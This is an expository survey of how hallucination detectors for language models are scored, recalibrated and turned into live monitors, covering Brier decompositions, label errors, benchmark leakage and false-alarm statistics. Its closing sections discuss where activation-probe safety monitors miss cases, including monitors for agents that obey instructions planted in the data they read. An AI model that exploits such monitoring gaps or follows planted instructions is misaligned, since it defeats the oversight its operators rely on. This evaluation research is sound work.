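Bins also upset Murphy's decomposition. The Brier score of the eight answers is 0.20. With two bins, the reliability term is 0, resolution is 0.0625 and uncertainty is 0.25, which add up to only 0.1875. The three terms treat all the scores in a bin as equal to their average, so the full equation needs two more:

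Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + *V* − 2*C*

Here *V* is the average variance of the scores within the bins, and *C* is the average covariance between scores and outcomes within them. *V* is a penalty for the spread of scores inside a bin, and *C* is a credit for giving the higher scores in the bin to the hallucinations. In the example, *V* is 0.0125, exactly the missing amount. *C* is zero because the one hallucination in the lower bin scores slightly below that bin's average, which cancels out the correct ranking in the upper bin.

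*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives limits on the bias of ECE for bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of cases, and uses them to find the best number of bins. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates the average absolute gap without bins. The method requires only an estimate of whether each score is too high or too low, not by how much. It then averages over all cases, using outcome minus score where the score is too low and score minus outcome where it is too high. Getting the direction wrong biases the result, but only slightly where the gap is small.

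### CORP, worked on eight answers

Dimitriadis and colleagues' method, CORP, uses the data to determine the bins. It assumes only that hallucinations do not become rarer as the score rises. It recalibrates the scores by isotonic regression, using the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

The algorithm begins by treating each outcome in the table above as a group of its own, in order of score, and merges neighbours whenever the frequency falls:

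1. The first two outcomes are 0 and 1, which is a rise, so they stay separate.
2. The third is 0, a fall from 1. The algorithm merges the second and third answers into a group with a frequency of 1/2.
3. The fourth is also 0, which is below 1/2, so it joins the group and lowers the frequency to 1/3.
4. The fifth is 1 and the sixth is 0. They merge into a group with a frequency of 1/2, which is above 1/3 and can stay.
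5. The last two are both 1, so nothing more needs merging.

The recalibrated probabilities are 0 for the first answer, 1/3 for the next three, 1/2 for the next two and 1 for the last two. Answers with the same probability form a bin.

CORP then compares three Brier scores, as Siegert's version of the decomposition does. They are 0.200 for the original scores, 0.146 for the recalibrated probabilities and 0.250 for the base rate.

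miscalibration = 0.200 − 0.146 = 0.054

discrimination = 0.250 − 0.146 = 0.104

uncertainty = 0.250

The Brier score is always exactly equal to miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. When a detector uses only a few distinct scores and the observed frequency never falls as the score rises, miscalibration equals Murphy's reliability term and discrimination equals his resolution term.

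Murphy's resolution and CORP's discrimination differ for a detector that ranks answers backwards. Swapping the constructed detector's scores of 0.1 and 0.9 left Murphy's resolution at 0.0569. CORP would merge all the swapped detector's answers into one group with a frequency of 20%, giving a discrimination of zero. Running CORP on the raw scores in a study like HalluScan would therefore reveal a reversed detector.

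Merging creates ties, which can raise AUROC. In the example, AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.84 because some hallucinations that scored below correct answers now tie with them.

CORP also overstates detectors' discrimination in small samples, because it fits the probabilities to the same labels it tests them on. If two answers, one of them a hallucination, get random scores, the hallucination scores higher half the time, and discrimination is then 0.25, the highest possible value. Otherwise the algorithm merges the two and discrimination is zero. A detector with no skill averages 0.125, so the 0.104 in the worked example is not evidence of skill. A serious test needs hundreds of answers or a separate set of labels for the recalibration.

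### Long answers, by claim and by sentence

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that score each claim or sentence of a long answer separately. Five language models wrote 500 short biographies each and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also split all the answers into claims and labelled each claim and sentence by comparing it with the Wikipedia article on the subject.

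Most of the detectors compare the answer with ten more answers to the same prompt. Entailment scoring averages the probability that each of the ten implies a given claim. Contrasted entailment does the same but ignores the probability that an answer neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Graph methods link claims to the answers that support them and measure how central each claim is in the resulting network. Other detectors turn the claim or sentence into a question and check whether the model answers it consistently, or ask the model how confident it is.

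The table shows results for biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detectors are scored on the probability they assign to a claim or sentence being right. The skill scores are calculated from the published Brier scores and accuracies, and rounding makes them uncertain by about 0.03.

| Unit | Detector | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Closeness in the network | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
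| Claim | Entailment | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Claim | Contrasted entailment | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Claim | PageRank in the network | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | −2.5 |
| Claim | Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Sentence | Entailment | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Sentence | Questions, exact match | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

PageRank and contrasted entailment rank claims equally well, but PageRank has a far worse Brier score. PageRank values add up to 1 over the network, which contains about 66 distinct claims and ten answers, so the average value is little more than 0.01, although 72% of the claims are right. Nearly all of PageRank's calibration error of 0.71 comes from that difference in scale.

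Exact match has the best ECE for sentences in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset. In the table, it is as well calibrated by this measure as the best claim detector, but it has no skill. No sentence detector clearly beats the base rate in any combination, excluding some Brier scores for Llama 4 sentences that are identical to that model's claim scores and look like a copying error. Many sentences contain several claims, and one wrong claim makes the whole sentence wrong.

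The measures also rank detectors differently for claims. For Llama 4 on the science and geography questions, stated confidence has a lower AUROC than entailment (0.63 against 0.67) but a better ECE (0.06 against 0.17) and a better Brier score (0.19 against 0.23). For GPT-4o's biographies, stated confidence and closeness tie on ECE at 0.09, but their Brier scores are 0.20 and 0.15. Always predicting the base rate would score 0.165, so closeness has skill and stated confidence does not, a difference that ECE doesn't show.

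### Is miscalibration harmless if it can be repaired?

Developers can reasonably argue that calibration is easier to fix than ranking, so they should choose the detector that ranks best and recalibrate it. Some uses don't require recalibration because they depend only on the order of the scores. For example, when Bouchard and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

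Forecasts of solar flares also support the reply. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared a Korean forecast with one from Trinity College Dublin. The Korean forecast had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, because it was better calibrated. But the Dublin forecast discriminates better, so with perfect recalibration it would score 0.159 against 0.176 for the Korean one. Someone choosing by the raw Brier score would reject the more informative forecast.

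Correcting a forecast's calibration can also reduce its discrimination, as the Niamey rain forecasts show. The raw forecasts came from the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its weather model 52 times. They had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the base rate's 0.244. Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested a statistically corrected version. The correction cut miscalibration from 0.066 to 0.018, but discrimination fell from 0.044 to 0.030. The corrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.232, better than the base rate's.

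Recalibration also needs labels. To measure a frequency near 80% to within 5 percentage points, a company needs about 250 labelled answers at that score. High scores are scarce when hallucinations are rare. At a base rate of 2%, the constructed detector gave a score of 0.9 to only 3.25% of answers, so random sampling would require nearly 9,000 labels to measure the frequency in that group as precisely. The company can save work by labelling extra high-scoring answers, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it estimates the base rate. Under CORP, halving the error in the estimated frequencies takes about four times as many labels if the detector uses a few fixed scores, but about eight times as many if its scores are continuous.

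### Whether the repair lasts

Recalibrated probabilities depend on the answers used to fit them. If someone recalibrated self-consistency on all 600 HalluScan answers, the lowest-scoring eighth of the answers would get a hallucination probability of about 36% and the highest-scoring eighth about 73%. Even the lowest probability is far too high for the ARC answers, of which only 2.5% are hallucinations, and even the highest is too low for the TruthfulQA answers, of which 93% are. The correction for a new base rate would help if hallucinations had the same distribution of scores in every dataset, and so did the other answers. That is doubtful here, since the detector's AUROC is 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.93 on ARC, although the ARC figure depends on only five hallucinations, all by the same model.

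Changing the model can affect a detector's calibration as much as changing the subject. Bouchard and colleagues reported that contrasted entailment had an ECE of 0.10 on biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.30 on those by Llama 4. On Llama 4's science and geography answers, the ECE was 0.15. A single recalibration curve is unlikely to suit all three cases.

Bouchard and colleagues report that thresholds transfer well between datasets. Entailment had an F1 of 0.84 on Llama 4's biographical claims with a threshold tuned on biographies, and 0.81 with one tuned on the science and geography questions. These F1 scores appear to count correct claims as the positives, and accepting every claim would also give 0.81. Even the threshold tuned for the science and geography claims did no better on them than accepting every claim.

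*HalluScan* has the same problem. Thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA had an average F1 of 0.82 on Natural Questions, below the 0.85 that comes from flagging every answer. On ARC, the same thresholds scored 0.06. A threshold can seem to transfer because both datasets have a similar base rate, even when the detector contributes nothing.

### Confident hallucinations

Recalibration can't separate hallucinations from correct answers that have the same scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied one cause of such hallucinations: spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that don't hold in every case. For example, a model may learn that people whose surnames end in "kov" tend to come from Russia, and then confidently give a Russian birthplace for someone born elsewhere.

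The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ; otherwise, the attribute was drawn at random. They then trained small language models on some of the profiles and tested five kinds of detector, including perplexity, entropy measures and a linear probe. Several worked well when ρ was zero, but all got much worse as ρ rose towards 0.9. The same happened when they trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the profiles.

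Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective. As ρ rose, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about people they had seen. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

In ordinary language models, nobody can set ρ, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a substitute. For questions from SimpleQA, they measured how often the people and things in the question appeared in the same articles as those in the model's answer. In tests that included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the models were more confident and more consistent when this overlap was greater. On two smaller open models, every detector got worse as the overlap increased, and in the top fifth by overlap, most were barely better than chance. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with invented people, because names that often appear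 together may have a real connection, and questions with high overlap may differ in other ways.

They also prove, for a simplified kind of model, that no fixed confidence threshold can identify unfamiliar cases where a correlation is strong. The model generalises from the pattern, so it is about as confident on new cases as on its training cases. But the theorem counts any answer about a new case as a hallucination, even a correct guess. In the strongly correlated cases, 99% of the labels follow the pattern, so most of those confident guesses would be right. The theorem therefore concerns distinguishing remembered answers from inferred ones, which is not quite the same as detecting false answers.

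A company that relies on a recalibrated detector is at risk if such patterns start to fail more often. Suppose 2% of the lowest-scoring answers were hallucinations when the company fitted its recalibration. If users start asking about people who don't fit the pattern, the rate might rise to 10%, but the model would be just as confident and the detector would still report 2%. The company could discover the change by labeling new answers and then recalibrate, but only by raising the figure to 10% for every answer with that score.

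## Question-answering detectors re-scored: when the labels are wrong

Recalibration, like every score described so far, treats the label as the truth. Meteorologists usually treat their observations the same way. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR) considers this acceptable when observation errors are small compared with the expected forecast errors.

Tornado reports may not meet that condition, because someone has to see a tornado for it to be reported. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias* (2019) estimates how many tornadoes go unreported in the central United States, where rural areas have few observers. If a forecaster correctly warns of a tornado that nobody sees, the warning counts as a false alarm. Some of Finley's 72 false alarms may therefore have been hits.

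Pilots' reports of ice on aircraft can be less reliable. Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, compared such reports with measurements from research aircraft. The research aircraft found icing in 43 of the 53 cases where pilots had reported it and in 17 of the 21 where they had reported none, which is 81% both times. In this small and unrepresentative sample, the pilots' reports therefore gave no information about whether there was icing.

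### Labels made by counting shared words

Many studies of hallucination in question answering have labeled answers using ROUGE, a measure designed for judging summaries. The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. The score is the harmonic mean of that sequence's share of the answer and its share of the reference. Researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

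If the reference answer is "Paris", a correct answer of *n* words that includes "Paris" scores 2/(*n* + 1), so it counts as a hallucination if it has six or more words. But if the reference is "the river Rhone", the wrong answer "the river Rhine" scores 0.67 and counts as correct.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested these labels against human judgement. They took 200 answers by Mistral 7B, a small open model, to real Google search questions. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE disagreed with GPT-4o-mini, a language-model judge that compared each answer's meaning with the reference. Three people labelled every answer and agreed closely with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80). The table gives the counts that reproduce the study's published rates.

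| Labeller | Marked as hallucinations | Really hallucinations | Hallucinations missed | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 167 | 67 (40%) | 3 | 0.14 |
| Language-model judge | 91 | 67 (74%) | 3 | 0.72 |

ROUGE marked 100 of the 130 correct answers as wrong. It would do better on ordinary answers, because the sample had a high share of disputed cases. The judge did much better but still marked 24 of the correct answers as wrong. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that automatic measures of hallucination often don't match human judgments and that language-model judges do best overall.

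Janiak and colleagues then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. These are the AUROCs for Mistral's answers to the Google questions:

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (variety in the activations) | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Eigenscore (spread of activations across samples) | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |
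| Length-normalised entropy | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Janiak and colleagues describe the fall in perplexity's score as 45.9%, but they divide by the new value. As a share of the old value, the fall is 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over the 0.5 expected by chance. Semantic entropy also rose from fourth place to first. The effect was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, and some of its results improved, such as perplexity's score on trivia questions, which rose from 0.73 to 0.79.

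Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE gives long answers lower scores, and several detectors' scores also depend on length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. When a detector gives a long, correct answer a high hallucination score and ROUGE also labels the answer wrong, the detector's error is counted as a success. In one test, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts. After four repetitions, the AUROC against ROUGE labels rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

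Length is also a real clue to hallucination. When the judge labeled the answers and the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 on Mistral, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for Eigenscore. But how useful length is depends on the prompt. Wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones when the researchers asked for concise answers. The average lengths were the same when they asked for long answers, so a length-based detector would be almost useless there.

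### Labels that leak into the input

A detector's input can spoil a test by revealing the labels, even when the labels are correct. This is like letting a forecaster read the rain gauge before making the forecast. Correcting any wrong labels would not help, because the fault is in the input.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for such leaks in six test sets. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B and a few of them on 11 other open models. In four of the test sets, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. They measured the leak with a baseline that compares only the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers, without access to the model. The table shows its AUROC alongside those of two probes trained on labelled answers. SAPLMA reads activations from one layer of the model, and DRIFT reads how activations change between layers.

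| Test set | Both answers in the prompt | Wording alone | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | No | n/a | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The wording baseline needs the reference answer, so nobody could use it in practice. Its score of 0.98 on HaluEval shows that the wording reveals the label, but not that any particular detector relies on the wording. SAPLMA and most of the other methods stayed near chance on HaluEval despite this leak. DRIFT's AUROC dropped from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions, which is more direct evidence that DRIFT relied on the wording.

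On HaluBench, only probes trained on labels did well. DRIFT and SAPLMA averaged 0.88 across the 12 models, while no label-free method scored above 0.68 on Llama. However, the wording baseline, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu elsewhere describe as at chance, reached 0.77 there, so the probes may also owe part of their success to wording.

RAGTruth, where mixing tasks had inflated ReDeEP's score, was the hardest set. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Their results table also lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39, but most were close to 0.5. RAGTruth's errors can be detected, however. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the question-answering part and caught 86% of the hallucinations. The published rates imply that it also wrongly flagged about 20% of the correct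 answers. The probes may have had a harder task because Llama's activations came from reading responses by six older models rather than writing its own.

HaluEval has another weakness, even when the detector sees only one answer. ChatGPT wrote its hallucinated answers on request, and these can differ from natural errors. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, or 0.96 for one variant of its detector. On 106 claims about biomedical research, the AUROC was 0.52. In the same study, removing the source text from the input lowered F1 on HaluEval's question-answering part only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the detector was hardly using the source to judge whether it supported an answer. The source mattered more for summaries, where F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73.

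Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a model separately for each test set. It caught 99% of the hallucinations in HaluEval but only 70% of the natural ones in the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

### How label errors change AUROC

Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are hallucinations, a base rate of 2%. A labeller catches all 200 but also marks 2% of the correct outputs, which adds 196. Nearly half of the 396 labelled hallucinations are then correct outputs. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.90 and the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to its scores. The 196 mislabelled outputs score like any other correct output, so they win only half of their comparisons:

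measured AUROC = (200 × 0.90 + 196 × 0.50) / 396 = 0.70

Even a perfect detector would appear to have an AUROC of only 0.75. AUROC also loses its independence from the base rate. The next table keeps the detector and the labeller's error rates the same:

| Base rate | Share of labelled hallucinations that are correct outputs | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 7% | 0.87 |
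| 2% | 49% | 0.70 |
| 0.4% | 83% | 0.57 |

Missed hallucinations lower the measured AUROC far less when hallucinations are rare. If the labeller missed 10% of the 200 hallucinations but never marked a correct output as one, the measured AUROC would still be 0.90, because only 20 of the 9,820 outputs labelled correct would be hallucinations.

Labelling mistakes that are related to the detector's scores can raise AUROC instead. Suppose a second detector scores outputs by length, and length is unrelated to whether they are hallucinations, so its true AUROC is 0.50. If the 196 mislabelled outputs are the longest correct ones, as they might be with ROUGE, its measured AUROC is 0.75. The useless detector then has a higher measured AUROC than the good one, even though the labeller has the same error rates in both cases.

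Chen and colleagues measured both effects on their own test set. Their detector was a language-model judge with three examples in its prompt. Against carefully checked human labels, its F1 was 0.69. Randomly flipping 15% of the labels lowered this to 0.61. Replacing the human labels with labels from the same judge without the examples raised it to 0.93, although only 75% of those labels were right. The two versions of the judge made many of the same mistakes, which were scored as correct.

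### Why a proper scoring rule does not help

To see the effect on calibration, we can take the constructed detector at a 2% base rate, after the correction that made its probabilities match the true frequencies. The labeller again marks 2% of the correct outputs in each group.

| Stated probability | True frequency | Frequency according to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.050 | 5.0% | 6.9% |
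| 0.246 | 24.6% | 26.1% |

The detector is perfectly calibrated, but the labels give it a reliability term of 0.0004. That is about a fifth of its resolution. A developer who trusted the labels would recalibrate the detector to the frequencies in the last column:

| | Checked against the truth | Checked against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability term before recalibration | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Reliability term after recalibration | 0.0004 | 0 |
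| Skill before recalibration | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Skill after recalibration | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Recalibration improves the measured skill but reduces the real skill. Using the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score would not change this. If the true chance of a hallucination is *q*, the chance that the labeller marks the output is *q* + 0.02(1 − *q*), and a detector gets its best expected score under every proper scoring rule by reporting this second probability. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) makes the general point that proper scores favour good forecasts of the observation rather than of the truth. A change in the quality of the observations can also hide a real change in the forecasts.

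Ferro does offer a remedy for cases where the observer's error rates are known. The corrected score has to equal the ordinary score on average, whatever the truth is. For the labeller in this example, the Brier penalty stays at (1 − *p*)² when the label is "hallucination", and when the label is "correct" it becomes

(*p*² − 0.02(1 − *p*)²) / 0.98

A correct output has a 2% chance of the first penalty and a 98% chance of the second, so its average penalty is *p*², as it should be. Individual penalties can be negative, and the corrected scores vary more than ordinary ones. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) derives another correction that varies less, but it also requires the probability of each possible truth given the observation.

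These corrections require accurate error rates. In the AUROC example, using the true error rate of 2% corrects the measured 0.70 to 0.90. Assuming 1% would give 0.77, and assuming 3% would give 1.31, which is impossible. To measure a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, a company would need to test the labeller on about 3,000 outputs known to be correct.

### Getting better labels

Correcting the labels themselves often takes less work. In the example, a careful reviewer could recheck the 396 labelled hallucinations, remove the 196 mistakes and restore the AUROC to 0.90. The reviewer should not see the detector's scores, and should also check a random sample of the other outputs in case the labeller misses hallucinations.

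Using two labellers and counting an output as a hallucination only when both mark it would also help. If each wrongly marks 2% of correct outputs and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly mark only about four of the 9,800 correct outputs, and the measured AUROC will be 0.89. If the second labeller repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the measured AUROC will be only 0.77. Two people who misread the same difficult passage, or two models with similar training data, could easily repeat each other's mistakes.

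Labeling answers correctly can be hard. Chen and colleagues' annotators compared each sentence of an answer with a source of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, individual labels were right about 77% of the time, and labels on which two annotators agreed were right 89% of the time. If the annotators' mistakes had been independent, the second figure would have been at least 92%, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. For a third of the data, Chen and colleagues started with two annotators and added up to four more when they disagreed. For the rest, they used three annotators per answer, after dropping the weakest with the help of the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rates from the pattern of agreement.

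Combining sentence labels into a label for the whole answer can create new errors. Chen and colleagues follow the common practice of labelling an answer unfaithful if any sentence in it is unfaithful. If a labelling process wrongly marks 2% of faithful sentences as unfaithful, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly mark about 18% of faithful ten-sentence answers.

From this work they propose seven requirements for a test set. The hallucinations should occur naturally rather than be written on request, and people should verify the labels used for testing. The set should include long source documents, several language models, several subjects, and both claims that contradict the source and claims that the source doesn't mention. It should also supply training labels with realistic errors, so that developers can see how well their detectors handle them. Their own test set, TRIVIA+,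 meets all seven requirements, as expected given that they wrote them. None of the 23 earlier test sets they examined does.

The requirements for natural errors and verified labels address the problems in HaluEval and in ROUGE-based tests. But the list doesn't include a realistic base rate, and 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are hallucinations. Chen and colleagues raised that share by choosing questions on which one model's answer had little word overlap with the reference. They used ROUGE to select questions, not to label answers. They found that detectors' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05 between levels of overlap.

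The list also leaves out simple checks for leaks. Developers could report how well answer length predicts the label, and how much a detector's score falls when they remove the source. The second check had already shown that the HaluEval detector relied little on the source when checking answers to questions.

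## Activation probes as safety monitors: from a score to an alarm

With good labels, a company can tell how far to trust a detector's scores, but if it runs the detector while its model is writing, it must also decide when to interrupt. Probes suit live monitoring because they use activations that the model computes anyway. To turn a probe into a monitor, a developer needs a score for each piece of text, a rule for combining the scores, a threshold, and an action to take when the combined score exceeds it.

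Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built such a monitor for invented names, dates and citations in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). For every token, their probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at a layer near the end of the network and converts it to a probability. A name or citation usually spans several tokens, and its score is the highest among them, because the error is often in one place. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. In one experiment, the monitor stopped the model as soon as any token scored above the threshold and replaced the answer with a statement that the model didn't know.

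The table shows results for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The adapters in the last row are small trainable additions to the model's layers.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes did about as well on medical questions, which were not in their training data. But a 10% false-positive rate is high for a text full of names and dates. At that rate, 64% of the best probe's flags would be correct if a fifth of the entities were invented, but only 13% would be correct if 2% were invented.

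The rates are also approximate, because Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the entities using web search. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities as errors.

Stopping the model also prevents some correct answers. On short factual questions, Llama attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold raised the share of its answers that were correct, but reducing hallucinations by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this approach too unreliable for production.

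Later monitors also rank claims well but miss many hallucinations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses one probe to find where each factual claim begins and ends and another to score it. The scoring probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked out. In use, the monitor had to find the claims itself and read the activations of a retrained model. With a threshold of 0.7, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, but it caught only 56% of all hallucinations.

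A threshold can also fail when the ranking is good. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), the variant with the best AUROC lost much of its F1 on one of two models because its threshold didn't suit other datasets. Another detector correctly flagged no hallucinated tokens on one dataset, so its F1 there was zero.

Waiting for more text helps somewhat. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector on unfinished answers to questions that need several steps of reasoning. The detector's AUROC was 4.9 percentage points higher on complete answers than on the first 5% of their tokens. An early alarm would therefore have been somewhat less accurate, but the detector could still use the full question from the start.

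### What one false alarm counts

A false-positive rate of 5% can refer to tokens, claims, answers or whole sessions. If a monitor checks an AI agent at each of ten steps and wrongly raises an alarm at 5% of safe steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe session is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate per step and the false alarms are independent, about 40% of ten-step sessions will have at least one false alarm. With 20 steps, the share rises to 64%. To keep it at 5% for ten-step sessions, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. If the false alarms were not independent, the share of ten-step sessions affected at the original 5% rate could range from 5%, if they always occurred together, to 50%, if they never did.

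The difference is even larger for tokens. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) used RAGTruth texts of about 120 tokens. To wrongly interrupt only 1% of the clean texts, a monitor would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000 tokens.

Even with one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, Itkin's four main detectors caught 24% to 40% of the hallucinations, although according to the study's summary, all of them caught less than a third. When the fastest detector raised an alarm, it took an average of 11.5 tokens to do so. The average hallucinated passage is only about 11 tokens long, so the reader may already have seen all of it by then.

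Itkin compares this delay with a theoretical minimum from industrial quality control. If each hallucinated token supplies *D* units of evidence and the monitor may raise one false alarm per *γ* correct tokens, the shortest possible average delay is about

ln *γ* / *D* = ln 100 / 3.5 = 1.3 tokens

The minimum is probably too optimistic, since it treats the evidence from successive tokens as independent. Most of the gap comes from compressing 33 measurements into one score, which keeps less than a quarter of the evidence, and rescaling the score can't recover the rest.

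Token-level AUROC doesn't measure this delay, and neither do token-level precision and recall, the main measures in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). Precision and recall also give a false passage of ten tokens ten times the weight of a one-token wrong number, even though the wrong number may matter more to the reader.

### Why a 5% limit needs 59 safe cases

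A developer can set the threshold at the highest score the monitor gives to *m* cases known to be safe, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. The true false-positive rate can exceed 5% only if none of the *m* cases came from the highest-scoring 5% of all safe cases. The chance of that is 0.95ᵐ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. The developer therefore needs at least 59 safe cases to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%. A limit of 10% needs 29 cases, and a limit of 1% needs 299.

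With only 59 cases, the developer has to use the highest score as the threshold, and the monitor may then miss nearly everything. With more cases, the threshold can be lower. For a 5% limit, it can be the second-highest score with 100 cases and the twelfth-highest with 372.

The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task do not count as ten cases. They must also resemble the cases the monitor will be used on. Safe cases can't be used to measure how many unsafe ones the monitor will catch, so that needs a separate test.

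### An audit of four monitoring tasks

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) applied these rules to probes on four tasks: predicting whether a user's message concerns a high-stakes matter, whether a model will refuse a request, whether an agent will obey instructions planted in the data it reads, and whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task. None of these tasks involves false statements, so the results don't measure hallucination detection, but the statistical problems are the same.

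Gao set each threshold using separate safe cases, to limit false alarms to 5% or 10%. In the table, the monitors for messages and refusals combine activations with features of the text, while the others use activations alone.

| Prediction | AUROC | Safe cases for setting the threshold | Detected at the 5% limit | Detected at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
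| High-stakes message | 0.957 | 69 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusal | 0.935 | 372 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Obeying planted instructions, last token | 0.803 | 100 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |
| Obeying planted instructions, average over tokens | 0.922 (per attempt) | 100 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Failing a web task | 0.874 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold | n/a |

The monitor for high-stakes messages missed 36% of them at the 5% false-positive limit, despite an AUROC of 0.957. This was partly because the threshold was cautious. With only 69 safe cases, it had to be the highest safe score, and the actual false-positive rate was 0.7%. A larger calibration set might allow a lower threshold and more detections. For refusals, the overlap between scores mattered more than the cautious threshold. Even when Gao dropped the 95% confidence requirement, a monitor based on activations alone detected only 75% of refusals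 at the 5% limit.

Adding activations to a text-only monitor raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% for high-stakes messages and from 61% to 72% for refusals.

The monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed planted instructions. The AUROC is calculated from single attempts, but each case consists of ten attempts at the same task. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scores above the threshold, so keeping false alarms rare requires a threshold above the highest safe score in nearly every case. In this test, that threshold was also higher than the score of every unsafe attempt. With only 38 cases, two fewer than Gao had planned, the true detection rate could be as high as 9%.

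The results depend heavily on the number of attempts per case. When Gao recalculated them for a single attempt, a text-only monitor detected 5 of 14 cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 for ten attempts. A company whose agent tries each task once therefore can't use the ten-attempt results.

Other monitors on the same task raised too many alarms. With thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, the rate was 18.7% for a probe on the last token and 20% for the probe combined with text features. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the probe would have had only a 0.2% chance of raising at least 14 false alarms in 75 cases, as it did. The text-only monitor also had a rate of 20%, so the mismatch isn't specific to activations.

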